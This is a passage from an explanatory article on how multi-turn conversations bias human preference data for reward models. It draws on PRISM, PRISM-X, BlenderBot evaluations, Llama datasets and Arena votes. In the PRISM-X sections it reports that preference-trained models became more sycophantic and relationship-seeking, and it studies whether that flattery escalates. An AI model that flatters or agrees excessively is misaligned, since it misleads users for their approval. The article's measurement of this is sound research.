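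Accuracy can stay constant even when the comparisons are biased. The test conversations came from the same workers under the same rules, so histories missing from the training data are missing from the test data too. Path dependence can even make choices easier to predict. In the earlier example, where people differ in their taste for short replies, a reward model that always predicts the shorter reply is right 55% of the time. At the second turn, one that predicts whichever length the person picked before is right 63% of the time. Such a gain could hide a real decline elsewhere, and it wouldn't help with a new user who had never picked anything.

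### How PRISM locked people in

PRISM came from a different kind of project, a study of how preferences vary between people. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through a website for paid research participants. All of them filled in a survey about themselves, and 1,396 then talked to language models in November and December 2023. The researchers asked each of these participants to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something connected to their values, and two about a controversial subject.

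In the first turn, up to four models, drawn at random from a pool of 21, replied. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the website recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. In each later turn, they rated two replies sampled from the model they had scored highest in the first turn.

Participants had to continue each conversation for at least one turn after the first, and the instructions asked them to vary the length between 2 and 10 turns. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Two turns was the most common length, and the number of conversations dropped steeply at longer lengths. Only 74 participants stopped at two turns in all of their conversations.

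Participants had to complete a second turn, so attrition can't explain a change in scores from the first turn to the second. The change must come from lock-in or from the conversation itself. From the third turn on, attrition can also contribute.

However, some PRISM participants wrote a second message only because they had to. In WildChat, where users could stop whenever they liked, most conversations ended after one turn. How long PRISM conversations continued after the second turn is also a poor guide to when people would naturally stop, because participants were partly following an instruction to vary the length. They might have continued a conversation because they were enjoying it or because their previous one had been short.

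### How often a model competes with itself

PRISM contains 8,011 conversations with 27,172 rated turns. In the 19,161 turns after the opening ones, or 70.5% of the total, both replies came from the same model. PRISM offers more comparisons between models than this share suggests, because four replies at an opening turn form six pairs, while two replies at a later turn form only one. If every opening turn had four replies, there would be 48,066 pairs of replies from different models, and only 28.5% of all pairs would compare a model with itself.

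Some opening turns had fewer than four replies because the website dropped any model that failed or took more than 30 seconds. Kirk and colleagues count 42,306 pairs of different models, so the share is 31.2%.

Anyone who trains a reward model on PRISM must choose one of these ways of counting, perhaps without noticing. The table includes a third way, which pairs the chosen reply with each rejected reply and yields 22,038 pairs from the 30,049 rated opening replies.

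| How each turn becomes training pairs | Pairs from opening turns | Pairs from later turns | Same-model share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair per turn | 8,011 | 19,161 | 70.5% |
| Chosen reply against each rejected one | 22,038 | 19,161 | 46.5% |
| All possible pairs | 42,306 | 19,161 | 31.2% |

A reward model trained on one pair per turn learns mostly from pairs of similar replies, written by a model that the person already liked. If it is trained on all possible pairs, it learns mostly from opening turns, but six pairs from one message are far from independent, as the InstructGPT paper found.

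Pairs of replies from the same model are useless for ranking models, but they can be valuable for training a reward model, which usually has to distinguish between replies that one policy might write. Almost all of Anthropic's base set consists of such pairs, because the company had only one suitable model at the time, and its researchers trained useful reward models on them.

### Higher scores and narrower ranges

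In PRISM, the mean score rose after the opening turn, and the range of scores within a turn narrowed. Kirk and colleagues expected both changes because people had by then settled on the model they liked best, and its two samples were similar.

But some of this change is arithmetic. The opening mean includes the ratings of up to three models that the participant then dropped, so removing them raises the mean even if nobody's opinion changes. The range also usually shrinks when there are fewer scores. If scores are independent and normally distributed, the expected range is 2.06 standard deviations for four scores and 1.13 for two, so it would fall by 45% even if the later replies were as different as the opening ones. Only a larger fall would be evidence that people saw less difference between the later replies. The average gap between two randomly chosen scores from the same turn would be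 a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on the number of replies.

The slider may have narrowed the later scores further. Most people's opening scores were spread widely around the middle of the scale, while their later scores bunched towards the top. Someone who has already given a reply 95 points has little room to show that the next one is much better.

### Why the ranking uses only opening turns

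Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models using only the first turn, when each person saw a random selection of models that all answered the same message. The average participant rated 14 models. Which ratings were missing didn't depend on what the participant would have thought of the unrated models, except for models that often failed or responded slowly. The researchers therefore chose a ranking method that doesn't favor models that appear more often.

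At later turns, however, no two models answer the same message, and people rate a model only if they have just preferred it to the alternatives. This selection inflates the model's scores, as in the two-model example.

That kind of inflation depends on people preferring different models, and in PRISM they did. In the US sample, even the most popular model came top in only 45% of the conversations in which it appeared, compared with about 25% expected by chance with four replies. In the rest, people continued with a different model. Differences in taste are only part of the reason, since luck and the choice of topic also affect which model wins.

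Topic can also bias a ranking based on later turns. Zephyr 7B ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those with no set topic, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. If people tend to lock in a model on the topics it handles well, its later turns will contain more of those topics. The ranking would then compare models on different mixes of topics.

PRISM also has little data on how conversations recover from a refusal. In 9% of conversations, at least one opening reply contained a stock refusal phrase. In 73% of these cases, people chose a model that hadn't refused, so only about 2.4% of all conversations, or roughly 195, continued with a model that had just refused.

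The 73% is about what random choice would produce if one of the 3.75 replies in an average opening turn was a refusal, so it is weak evidence of a dislike of refusals. The scores are better evidence, because refusals got about 9 points less than other replies after allowing for length, formatting and a few other features.

### Keeping later replies different

When collecting preferences for *Llama 2*, Meta avoided PRISM's narrow later comparisons by having annotators choose between replies from two variants of the model, sampled at varied temperatures. The dialogues averaged 3.9 turns, and Meta added new variants as training progressed.

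Results from the same project show that preference labels carry less information when replies are nearly equal. The Llama 2 reward model for helpfulness correctly predicted 81% of the choices annotators marked "significantly better", but only 55% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure", where guessing would get 50%. The developers also changed the training loss so that strong preferences had to produce larger differences in score. This lets the reward model learn more from clear choices, but it can't add information to the unclear ones.

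*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also reports judgements at every turn, again comparing replies from different models. General English conversations were both the most common and the longest, so the later turns are less varied than the dataset as a whole. General English supplied 82% of all comparisons, and reasoning and tool use supplied 6%. If each turn yields one comparison, those shares become 87% and 3% after the opening turn. A reward model trained on these data would have had few examples of someone correcting a calculation at the third turn.

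A single model can also be made to give varied replies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries. The conversations lasted two to four turns, and at each turn one Llama model wrote four replies. It wrote them together, under an instruction to represent diverse values, so that each reply made another of the same kind less likely. At the first turn, one of the four was an ordinary reply instead.

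To test this method, the researchers compared three sources of replies to PRISM's opening messages: ordinary samples from a single model, PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and sets of deliberately diverse replies from a single model. GPT-4o then chose the replies that best expressed a particular value. The researchers trained a small Llama model on these choices, and GPT-4o judged whether the trained model expressed the value more than the original did. The table gives win rates in per cent for training with DPO, where 50 means no change. "Survival" means an emphasis on economic and physical security.

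| Value rewarded | One model, ordinary samples | PRISM's 21 models | One model, diverse replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8 | 52.7 | 70.1 |
| Traditional | 48.9 | 56.3 | 81.2 |
| Self-expression | 67.6 | 63.2 | 95.8 |
| Survival | 50.9 | 61.6 | 80.8 |

The first column is the closest to PRISM's later turns, since all the replies are ordinary samples from one model. Training on these samples had almost no effect for traditional and survival values, probably because they rarely gave the judge a suitable reply to choose. In a separate test with everyday prompts, an average of 15% of sets of four ordinary samples contained a reply with traditional values, compared with 60% of diverse sets, averaged across models.

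More surprisingly, replies from 21 different models were not much better for learning about people's values. PRISM's lock-in may therefore have lost less information about values than the count of same-model turns suggests, because the opening turns weren't very informative either. To be informative, replies have to differ in the respect that people care about, and different models often give similar answers.

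The experiment is limited as evidence about conversations because it used only opening messages, and GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results. Human choices are less consistent than GPT-4o's and also depend on qualities like accuracy and length, in which ordinary samples may differ enough.

Diverse replies also don't stop earlier choices from shaping later comparisons, and might strengthen this effect. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of someone who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the conversation continues from the preferred reply, the two groups will probably go on to discuss different things, especially as annotators were instructed to keep all their messages in a conversation related. Their conversations would have diverged less if the two replies had been bland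 and similar.

Community Alignment can be used to study how people differ when they judge the same replies, because at least 10 annotators judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts. This overlap exists only at the opening turn, since annotators wrote all the later messages themselves. HelpSteer3-Preference uses no live conversations, which allows several people to judge the same replies late in a conversation.

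## Experiments with people

A dataset collected under one continuation rule can't show what people would have preferred under another. Experiments come closer to showing this when people judge the same models in several ways, or before and after a conversation.

### Five ways to compare the same chatbots

The most direct comparison of methods used chatbots from before ChatGPT. For *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, a team mostly from Facebook AI Research had crowdworkers chat with four versions of BlenderBot. The full version had 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuning on dialogue, and a minimum reply length of 20 tokens (roughly 15 words). The other three were the same except that one had only 90 million parameters, one had no dialogue fine-tuning, and one had no minimum length. Each worker played a character in a conversation that always began with "Hi!" and ended after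 six turns.

In one method, workers chose between two models' replies at every turn and the conversation continued with their choice. In another, people read two complete conversations, one with each model, and said which chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time. A variant used conversations that each model had held with itself. In the remaining two methods, workers chatted with one model at a time, marking each reply as they went and rating the model from 1 to 5 at the end. The team turned these marks and ratings into win rates by repeatedly drawing samples for two models and counting how often the full version scored higher.

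The table shows how often the full version won, in per cent, when the question was which chatbot or reply people preferred.

| Method | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against no fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, reply by reply | 74 | 49 | 93 |
| Two models, whole conversations with people | 77 | 56 | 70 |
| Two models, whole conversations with themselves | 82 | 55 | 66 |
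| One model, reply by reply | 55 | 59 | 64 |
| One model, whole conversation | 58 | 60 | 71 |

The fine-tuned model won 93% of the time when people compared individual replies and 70% when they compared whole conversations. The gap was wider when people judged which sounded more human, at 93% against 54%. For reply length, the two methods nearly agreed, at 74% and 77%. Each reply-by-reply figure comes from only about 40 conversations, so the standard error is about 4 points for a figure of 93% and about 7 for the 74%. The 23-point gap in the first comparison is therefore much too large to be chance, but the 3-point difference for reply length could easily be chance.

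### How the scoring widens the gap

The reply-by-reply figures use winner-takes-all scoring, in which the model that wins more turns of a conversation gets credit for the whole conversation. For example, a model that wins four of five turns scores 100% for that conversation instead of 80%. A model that is slightly ahead in most conversations can therefore have a very high win rate.

The team also left out the opening turn. Over the other five turns, the fine-tuned model won 82% of individual choices, and the version with longer replies won 67%. If every choice were independent, the two models would win a majority of choices in 96% and 80% of conversations, respectively. The actual figures were slightly lower, at 93% and 74%. This is consistent with one person's choices tending to go the same way, but the samples are too small to show that they do.

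Counting individual choices, the fine-tuned model's 82% is 12 points above the whole-conversation result, rather than 23. For reply length, the whole-conversation figure is higher. The version with longer replies won 67% of individual choices and 77% of whole conversations. The team chose the scoring and the turns that separated the models best, so 93% is close to the most favourable figure for the reply-by-reply method.

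It also assumed that the full version was better and treated a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive method. This assumption is reasonable for fine-tuning, since the model without fine-tuning often wrote replies that made little sense in context. It is less obviously reasonable for length, because people who see two whole conversations side by side can easily notice which is longer and may reward it even if the extra words add nothing.

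### Why the methods disagree

The team suggests that people are more likely to notice a nonsensical reply while taking part in a conversation than when reading it afterwards. This is plausible, since the people who compared whole conversations hadn't taken part in them. However, workers who chatted with a single model and rated it at the end favoured the fine-tuned model by about as much as the readers did, with an effective win rate of 71%. Taking part was evidently not enough to produce a gap as wide as 93 to 7, and seeing the alternative at every turn probably mattered too.

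The histories also differed. The fine-tuned model won most turns, so it had written most of the chatbot's side of the conversation that the other model had to continue. In the separate conversations, each model continued from its own earlier replies. The gap was smaller there, even though the weaker model's mistakes could have accumulated and made it look worse. Either the mistakes didn't accumulate much over six turns, or readers didn't notice them.

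When workers explained their choices between the large and small models' replies, the words that stood out included topics such as hiking, the beach and dogs. The workers were partly choosing what to talk about next, which is how path dependence begins. The team suggests training workers to judge general conversational quality rather than content that appeals to their interests.

When workers judged one model at a time, the results depended so much on the day of collection, perhaps because different workers were available, that the team had to run all four models at the same time.

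### Early and late turns

The opening turn was a poor guide to the rest of the conversation. These are the percentages of workers who preferred the full version's reply at each turn:

| Compared with | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter replies | 40 | 56 | 67 | 67 | 74 | 72 |
| Smaller model | 26 | 56 | 51 | 54 | 38 | 62 |
| No fine-tuning | 70 | 78 | 74 | 89 | 81 | 89 |

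The team describes the first one or two turns as closer to even, because greetings and pleasantries give people little to judge. That description fits the second turn better than the first. In the first turn, the large model lost badly to the small one, probably because the small model usually answered "Hi!" with a greeting and the large one often didn't.

If the study had locked people in after the opening turn, as PRISM did, 74% would have continued with the small model because of a greeting, although the two models were about equal from then on. 60% would have continued with the model that gave shorter replies, which won only a third of the later choices. PRISM participants wrote their own opening messages, so they could learn more about a model than they would from sending "Hi!", but many real conversations also begin with small talk.

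The win rates may have risen because the better model's advantages became clearer as the conversation went on. The continuation rule could also have caused the rise, if the favoured model was better at continuing a conversation that it had mostly written. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the chosen reply always entered the history.

Preference for a model's replies does not always rise over a conversation. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), participants chose between a model's reply and a person's at each of 23 turns, and the model's share of choices showed no significant trend (p = 0.504). Most participants preferred the person's reply at 20 of the turns, but the model's share varied from 5% at turn 12 to 68% at turn 19. The content of a turn therefore mattered more than its position, and variation this large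 could easily hide a moderate trend.

When people give a single rating at the end of a conversation, they may weight the turns unequally. The BlenderBot team used each worker's marks for individual replies to predict that worker's final rating, and later turns generally had more influence. This suggests a recency bias, in which people remember the last few replies best, but later replies may instead be more informative, because a contradiction can't appear until there is something to contradict. Showing different people the same exchanges in different orders would separate these explanations, but a natural conversation can't be reordered.

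### Predicting one kind of judgement from the other

In *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) used AI agents to develop 15,604 opening questions into branching conversations that mix text and images, with the agents writing both sides. Human annotators scored and compared individual turns in these conversations, then scored and compared the conversations as a whole.

Chen and colleagues trained small models on either preferences between turns or preferences between whole conversations, then tested whether they could predict the other kind. Both worked, but models trained on preferences between conversations did better at predicting the other kind. Chen and colleagues think this is because an overall preference reflects what someone generally wants, while a preference at one turn depends more on the immediate context. However, the models learned fine-grained preferences between turns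 better than preferences between conversations, so whole-conversation judgements may carry over well but be hard to learn from.

Some of the overlap may come from the procedure, because the annotators judged the turns first and may have based their overall verdict on those scores. Even so, some replies scored well individually while the conversation drifted away from the user's original aim and missed important steps.

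Models also became better at predicting preferences at later turns when they were trained on more of the first few turns, though the benefit shrank for turns further ahead. This is encouraging for anyone with little data from late turns, but it may not carry over to live conversations. The annotators judged finished conversations between AI agents, so their preferences didn't influence what the simulated user said next, as they would in a live conversation.

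AI judges could not replace the annotators. When five leading models of the time predicted which of two turns or conversations people had preferred, their average accuracy was between 50% and 55%, barely better than guessing. The models may do better on text alone, but the result is a reason to be cautious about experiments that rely entirely on AI judges.

### Four models at once

PRISM-X is the best test so far of whether first impressions persist through a conversation. In September 2025, almost two years after the original study, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of the 1,500 PRISM participants. They resembled the original group in age, gender, education and region, although people who return may be more interested in AI than those who don't.

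Each participant talked to four models. Three were based on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama. The first was the standard model, the second had further DPO training on the pooled PRISM preferences, and the third was trained similarly but also learned a representation of each participant's tastes. The fourth was a standard Llama, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, whose instructions described the participant.

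Each participant covered four topics: anything they liked, something related to their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. For each topic, they picked a favourite among the four opening replies, talked to the models in four parallel panels, and then ranked and rated the conversations. The models had anonymous labels and random positions on the screen.

The table compares the opening choices with the later judgements. The second column is estimated from the full rankings, and the third compares each model's average rating, out of 100, with the standard model's.

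| Model | Chosen at the opening turn | Chance of ranking first after the conversations | Rating compared with the standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on individual preferences | 31.8% | 31% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | 30% | +4.3 |
| Standard | 22.0% | 22% | 0 |
| Given a description of the participant | 17.7% | 17% | −3.6 |

The order of the models stayed the same and the percentages barely changed. Participants' hypothetical bids for a weekly subscription followed the same order, ranging from 43 cents more than for the standard model to 22 cents less. The only real uncertainty was about the top two models, whose difference was borderline significant at the opening turn and not significant in the rankings.

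The order of the models did not change, as it should have if conversations often revealed that the most attractive opening reply came from the worst model to talk to. This is good evidence against a large reversal for these models. It also makes rankings based only on opening turns, like the original PRISM ranking, more credible.

Several features of the study made a reversal unlikely, however. The conversations were short, with about three messages to each model. The opening reply was part of the conversation that people ranked, so the two judgements partly concerned the same text. Choosing a favourite at the start may also have made people more likely to favour it later. And three of the models were closely related. Comparing a model that asks a clarifying question with one that guesses an answer would be a tougher test.

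### A stable order with changing favourites

The unchanged percentages don't show that individuals kept their favourites. Suppose everyone's final favourite had nothing to do with their opening choice, but the overall percentages were those at the opening turn. The chance that someone would pick the same model twice would then be

0.318² + 0.285² + 0.220² + 0.177² = 0.26

The totals could be the same whether nobody changed their mind, 74% of people did, or everyone did.

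This matters for path dependence because the continuation rule acts on individuals. If many people would have changed their favourite after a few more turns, a lock-in rule would leave them with a model they no longer prefer, even if the overall ranking was right.

Changes in a participant's favourite model would also be hard to interpret. Participants ranked and rated the same four conversations within minutes, yet the two measures agreed on the best model in only 68.8% of cases. Someone whose opinion never changed could therefore appear to switch favourites quite often. To show that conversations change minds, a study would have to find more switching between the opening turn and the end than between two judgements of the same conversations.

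People who rated models in parallel judged them partly against each other, even though the scale was supposed to be absolute. When a technical failure prevented a model from producing its first reply, its rating fell by about 56 points, and each such failure raised the other models' ratings by an average of 1.7 points. A failure later in the conversation lowered a model's rating by only 8.5 points, but by then people had already seen at least one proper reply.

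### Length and flattery

The two models trained on PRISM preferences wrote longer replies. Their first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the standard model and 262 for the one with the description. After adjusting for four aspects of a reply's style, an additional 100 characters multiplied its odds of being chosen at the opening turn by 1.57.

Much of the trained models' advantage was related to response length. At the opening turn, training on individual preferences multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.46 compared with the standard model, but by only 1.14 after adjusting for length. For training on pooled preferences, the figure fell from 1.31 to 1.02, which is almost no advantage.

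The same adjustment is less reliable at the end of a conversation. Long replies may make people like a model, but people may also talk longer with a model they like, which makes it write more. Kirk and colleagues therefore relied on the first replies, whose length the rest of the conversation couldn't affect. This precaution is useful for any multi-turn dataset, since adjusting for something that is partly a result of preference can remove a real difference.

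They also had GPT-5.4 score the models' style from 1 to 10. The trained models scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy (excessive agreement, flattery and avoiding disagreement), 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool) and 0.46 higher on specificity (giving concrete and tailored answers).

Among conversations of equal length, people's ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by the differences between the models in each trait suggests that specificity added about 2.2 points to the trained models' ratings, sycophancy 1.1 and relationship-seeking 0.7. These are correlations, and the study didn't vary the traits independently.

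### Actions and stated preferences

In PRISM-X, people often said they preferred a different model from the one they wrote to first after the opening turn, or the one they wrote to most. These choices matched their stated preference only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance with four models.

Some of the disagreement may come from crude measurement, since many message counts must be tied when each model gets only about three messages. But people also have good reasons to keep writing to a model that isn't their favourite. They may want to give a weak model another chance, argue with it, or start with the panel on the left. Conversations with a later technical failure contained 1.85 more participant messages than other conversations. People may have repeated their requests, and longer conversations also had more opportunities to fail. Neither explanation would mean that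 people liked the model more.

This casts doubt on using conversation length as a measure of preference. It also shows that the usual continuation rules are artificial, because they always send the next message to the preferred reply or model, while people who can choose freely often write to another one.

The study offers some evidence on how strongly a model's replies affect what people write. GPT-5.4 also scored the participants' messages on six traits, including self-disclosure and how natural they sounded. Four of the traits didn't differ significantly between models, and the differences in the other two were tiny. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people's behaviour depends mostly on the person. That would limit path dependence in how people write, but not in what they write about, because the scores don't measure topic. People using four panels at once may also have sent similar messages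 to all of them, which they wouldn't do in an ordinary conversation.

### Do people and models flatter each other?

If flattery encourages flattery, a conversation could become more sycophantic from turn to turn. To test this, Kirk and colleagues scored each message and reply in conversations where the person sent at least three messages. They then used cross-lagged regression, a method for studying how two things influence each other over time.

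The method uses the past values of both variables to predict each one. As *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* explains, one kind of coefficient measures how stable each variable is, and another measures how well it predicts later changes in the other. For sycophancy, the main terms were

person(t) = 0.057 × model(t−1) + 0.17 × person(t−1) + …

model(t) = 0.151 × person(t) + 0.39 × model(t−1) + …

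When the model's last reply scored one point higher, the person's next message scored 0.057 points higher on average. When that message scored one point higher, the model's reply to it scored 0.151 points higher. The second effect occurs within a single turn, because the person's message comes before the model's reply. Relationship-seeking showed a similar pattern, with coefficients of 0.074 and 0.139.

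This loop is weak, though the researchers call it mutually reinforcing. A one-point increase in the model's sycophancy would raise its next score by 0.39 points directly and by 0.057 × 0.151 = 0.009 points through the person's message. After three turns, less than a tenth of the original point would remain, so the influence fades instead of escalating. People's own sycophancy scored the minimum of 1 in 90% of their conversations, so the estimates depend on the few who showed some.

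Even these small coefficients may not measure cause and effect. *Inconclusive prospective associations between maternal emotional expressiveness and children’s callous-unemotional traits* gives an example in which one variable seems to influence another with a coefficient of 0.33, although it has no direct effect and both depend on a common cause. It takes surprisingly little to produce this. If the earlier value of X and the earlier and later values of Y all have correlations of 0.5 with each other, the coefficient for X is

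(0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.33

The subject of a conversation might be the common cause. If Ana describes how badly her landlord has treated her, the model will probably agree with her, and she will probably welcome its sympathy. Both scores would rise even if neither influenced the other.

The regressions allowed each participant to have a different general level of sycophancy. This helps if some people are more agreeable than others, but it can't control for causes that change during the conversation, such as a move to a more emotional subject. *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* makes this point about a related method that also separates stable differences between people from changes over time.

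Measurement error causes a similar problem. *Unmasking artifactual links* points out that regression assumes perfect measurement of every possible common cause. GPT-5.4 gave very consistent scores when it graded the same conversations again, but it could still be consistently wrong about what counts as flattery. *Questionable prospective effects of self-esteem on anxiety and academic self-efficacy* argues that cross-lagged effects usually prove causality no better than ordinary correlations do.

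This criticism applies less to people's effect on models. A model's reply depends only on its instructions, its training, the text of the conversation and some randomness, so a researcher could rewrite a message to be less flattering and see how the reply changes. Models' effect on people is harder to test, since nobody can have the same conversation twice without remembering the first.

### Simulated participants

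Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's profile and stated preferences. In one version, it read the real person's four conversations and ranked them. In another, it was told only the topic area and held its own conversations with the four models before ranking them.

Both versions came close to the real overall results. Their estimated chances of ranking first correlated at 0.99 and 0.98 with those from people, though a correlation between four pairs of numbers is weak evidence by itself. The version that read the real conversations swapped the top two models relative to people's ranking.

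Predictions for individuals were much worse:

| | Same favourite as the person | Agreement on the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o after reading the person's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

Agreement on the full ranking is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for opposite ones. A third version of the simulation started from the real person's opening message, but this didn't noticeably improve the predictions, so the opening message was apparently not enough to predict the person's final preference.

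Position bias is one reason the averages can be right while the individual predictions are wrong. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model in its input best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%. People showed only a slight preference for the panel on the far right. Because the order was random, GPT-4o's bias helped each model about equally often and didn't change the overall ranking. But in any single case, the order could easily outweigh what the person would have liked.

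The simulated users also behaved differently during the conversation. Their average sycophancy score was 3.4, compared with 1.2 for people, and their messages sounded much less natural. They preferred safe topics such as remote work, while some people wanted to discuss abortion or immigration. The models became more sycophantic in response, by 0.4 points on average.

A more sycophantic reply had the same small association with a simulated user's next message as with a person's, 0.057. But when a simulated user was more sycophantic, the model's reply was slightly less so, with a coefficient of −0.084, compared with 0.151 for people. The models were the same, so the difference must come from the messages they received. The models may react differently to praise that is already excessive, as it often was in the simulated conversations.

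This is a problem for REFUEL, MTPO and the work on clarifying questions, which all relied on simulated users. If the simulated responses are wrong, a method that plans ahead may learn to steer conversations towards outcomes that real people wouldn't produce. GPT-4o with a written profile is a fairly simple simulator, and a model trained specifically to imitate people might do better.

### Random assignment of the continuation

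None of these experiments randomly assigned the continuation. The BlenderBot workers always continued with the reply they chose, and the PRISM-X participants continued with all four models. Neither design can show how a person's later preferences would have differed if the history had contained a different reply.

An experiment could test this directly by having people choose between two replies as usual, then tossing a coin to decide which reply the conversation continues with. In the earlier example of short and long replies, the second-turn results differed between the two histories (66% against 41%) only because people with different tastes had reached them. With the coin toss, both groups would have the same mix of tastes, and short replies would win 55% of comparisons in each. Any difference between the groups beyond chance would be an effect of the history.

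Such a study would need about 1,600 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 55%. This would be feasible, since PRISM had 8,011 conversations. PRISM's random tie-breaking already provides a small experiment of this kind, but it can't show what happens when people have to continue with a reply they liked less.

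## Feedback from public comparison sites and everyday use

Participants in those experiments judged replies because researchers asked them to, whereas visitors to public comparison sites and users of ordinary assistants choose whether and when to give feedback. Their feedback comes from real tasks and costs little to collect, but it depends on who chose to give it as well as on what they thought of the replies.

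### When Arena visitors vote

The best-known comparison site is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. As Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains, the same two anonymous models answer every message until the visitor votes. The site then reveals their names and draws two new models for the next message. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the ranking only if visitors cast them before seeing the names.

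According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which accompanied a release of 140,000 votes from 2025, both new models continue the conversation from the winning reply if there was one. If the visitor voted for a tie or said both replies were bad, each new model continues from the previous reply on its own side of the screen.

Suppose Ana votes for P's letter and asks for a firmer version. Models R and S then both continue from the letter. If she had voted for a tie, R would continue from the letter and S from Q's question about her country, so S would have to rewrite a letter that isn't in its history. Her next vote would be between replies to different histories, which isn't a comparison as defined earlier. A developer who trains a reward model on the released votes needs to find such pairs of replies and handle them separately.

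About 70% of the votes were the first in their conversation, and one conversation contained 118. Before 17.8% of the first votes, the conversation had already gone beyond one turn. Together, these figures give rough shares for three situations:

| When the visitor votes | Share of votes | What the two models' histories contain |
|---|---|---|
| At the opening turn | 58% | Only the visitor's message |
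| At a later turn, before any other vote | 12% | Each model's own earlier replies |
| After an earlier vote | 30% | The winning reply, or each side's own reply after a tie |

About 42% of votes follow at least one earlier model reply. When LMArena describes what visitors ask about, it counts each conversation once so that long ones don't dominate. But its ranking includes every vote, so the longest conversation has 118 times the weight of a conversation with one vote.

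### How later votes change the ranking

LMArena calculated the models' scores from first votes only and then from all votes. Including later votes lowered the scores of all Gemini models and, notably, of o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B. It raised the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Later votes are only about 30% of the total, so a small change in the overall score can reflect a much larger difference between first and later votes. If including later votes lowers a model's score by 3 points, its score from later votes alone would be roughly 10 points lower than its score from first votes.

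To find out why the Gemini models did worse, LMArena looked at conversations in which another Gemini model had written the winning reply. In those conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro's results fell much less from the first vote to the second, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell even less. LMArena suggests that Gemini models perform better when they continue from text by other Gemini models. The same analysis gave mixed results for OpenAI's models.

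The visitors' tastes could also produce this pattern. Visitors whose conversation history includes a winning Gemini reply have just voted for that reply, so they probably like the way Gemini models write. In the earlier example, short replies won 66% of second-turn comparisons among people who had picked a short reply first, even though the history had no effect on anyone's preference. The topic could also be a cause, because visitors who first voted for Gemini may have brought tasks that Gemini models handle well.

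Arena's design protects the comparison between the two new models. The site draws them after the vote, so neither gets an easier visitor or topic, and after a clear win both get the same history. But the visitor's vote determined that history. A difference between first and later votes can therefore come from the history, from attrition, or from the kinds of tasks that lead people to vote more than once.

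The models in that analysis are now old, but anyone can run the same check on later ones. Arena has released the full history of its leaderboards, with dozens of categories, which shows how the multi-turn ranking has differed from the overall one.

### Battles inside ordinary chats

Arena also lets visitors chat with a single model of their choice. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of these sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models, and in May 2026 it began counting the votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these battles include an earlier conversation and involve more long queries, hard prompts and coding than other battles. They also reach people who had not planned to compare models, although visitors can skip the vote.

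Arena found two biases in these votes. Visitors favoured the model on the left, and they favoured models from the same organisation as the one that had written the earlier replies. It corrected for both by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula. In simplified form, the log-odds that the left model A beats the right model B become

r(A) − r(B) + p + c × (same(A) − same(B))

Here p is the advantage of being on the left, same(A) is 1 if A comes from the same organisation as the earlier replies and 0 otherwise, and c is the advantage of sharing that organisation. If c were 0.2, a model would win 55% of its battles against an equally good rival from another organisation. Without the correction, the organisations whose models people already choose most often would gain the most.

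A single value of c is right only if every organisation gets the same advantage, and the 2025 analysis suggests that they don't. If the true advantage were 0.3 for one organisation and 0.1 for another, a common value of 0.2 would leave the first organisation's scores slightly too high and the second's slightly too low.

The estimate of c also mixes the effect of earlier replies with users' existing tastes, because people who chose to chat with one company's model probably already like its style. This hardly matters for a ranking, since the correction removes the average advantage whatever its cause, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know whether earlier replies change what people prefer. Arena's finding shows that knowing which model wrote the earlier replies helps predict which model wins the next vote, but it doesn't explain why.

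### Three signals from everyday use

Most assistants show one reply at a time, so their users can't choose between two. Developers have to rely on other signals:

| Signal | Who gives it | When | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit ratings, such as approve and disapprove buttons | The few users who press them | After a reply or at the end of a task | What everyone else thought |
| Messages that praise, correct or rephrase | Users who write again | One turn after the reply, or later | Whether the message judges the last reply or an earlier one |
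| Leaving or continuing | Everyone | After any reply | Whether the user succeeded or gave up |

Corrections are easy to misread because users make them only when they notice something wrong. Arena had this problem with its ranking of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks such as writing software. It originally based one of its measures, steerability, only on whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it.

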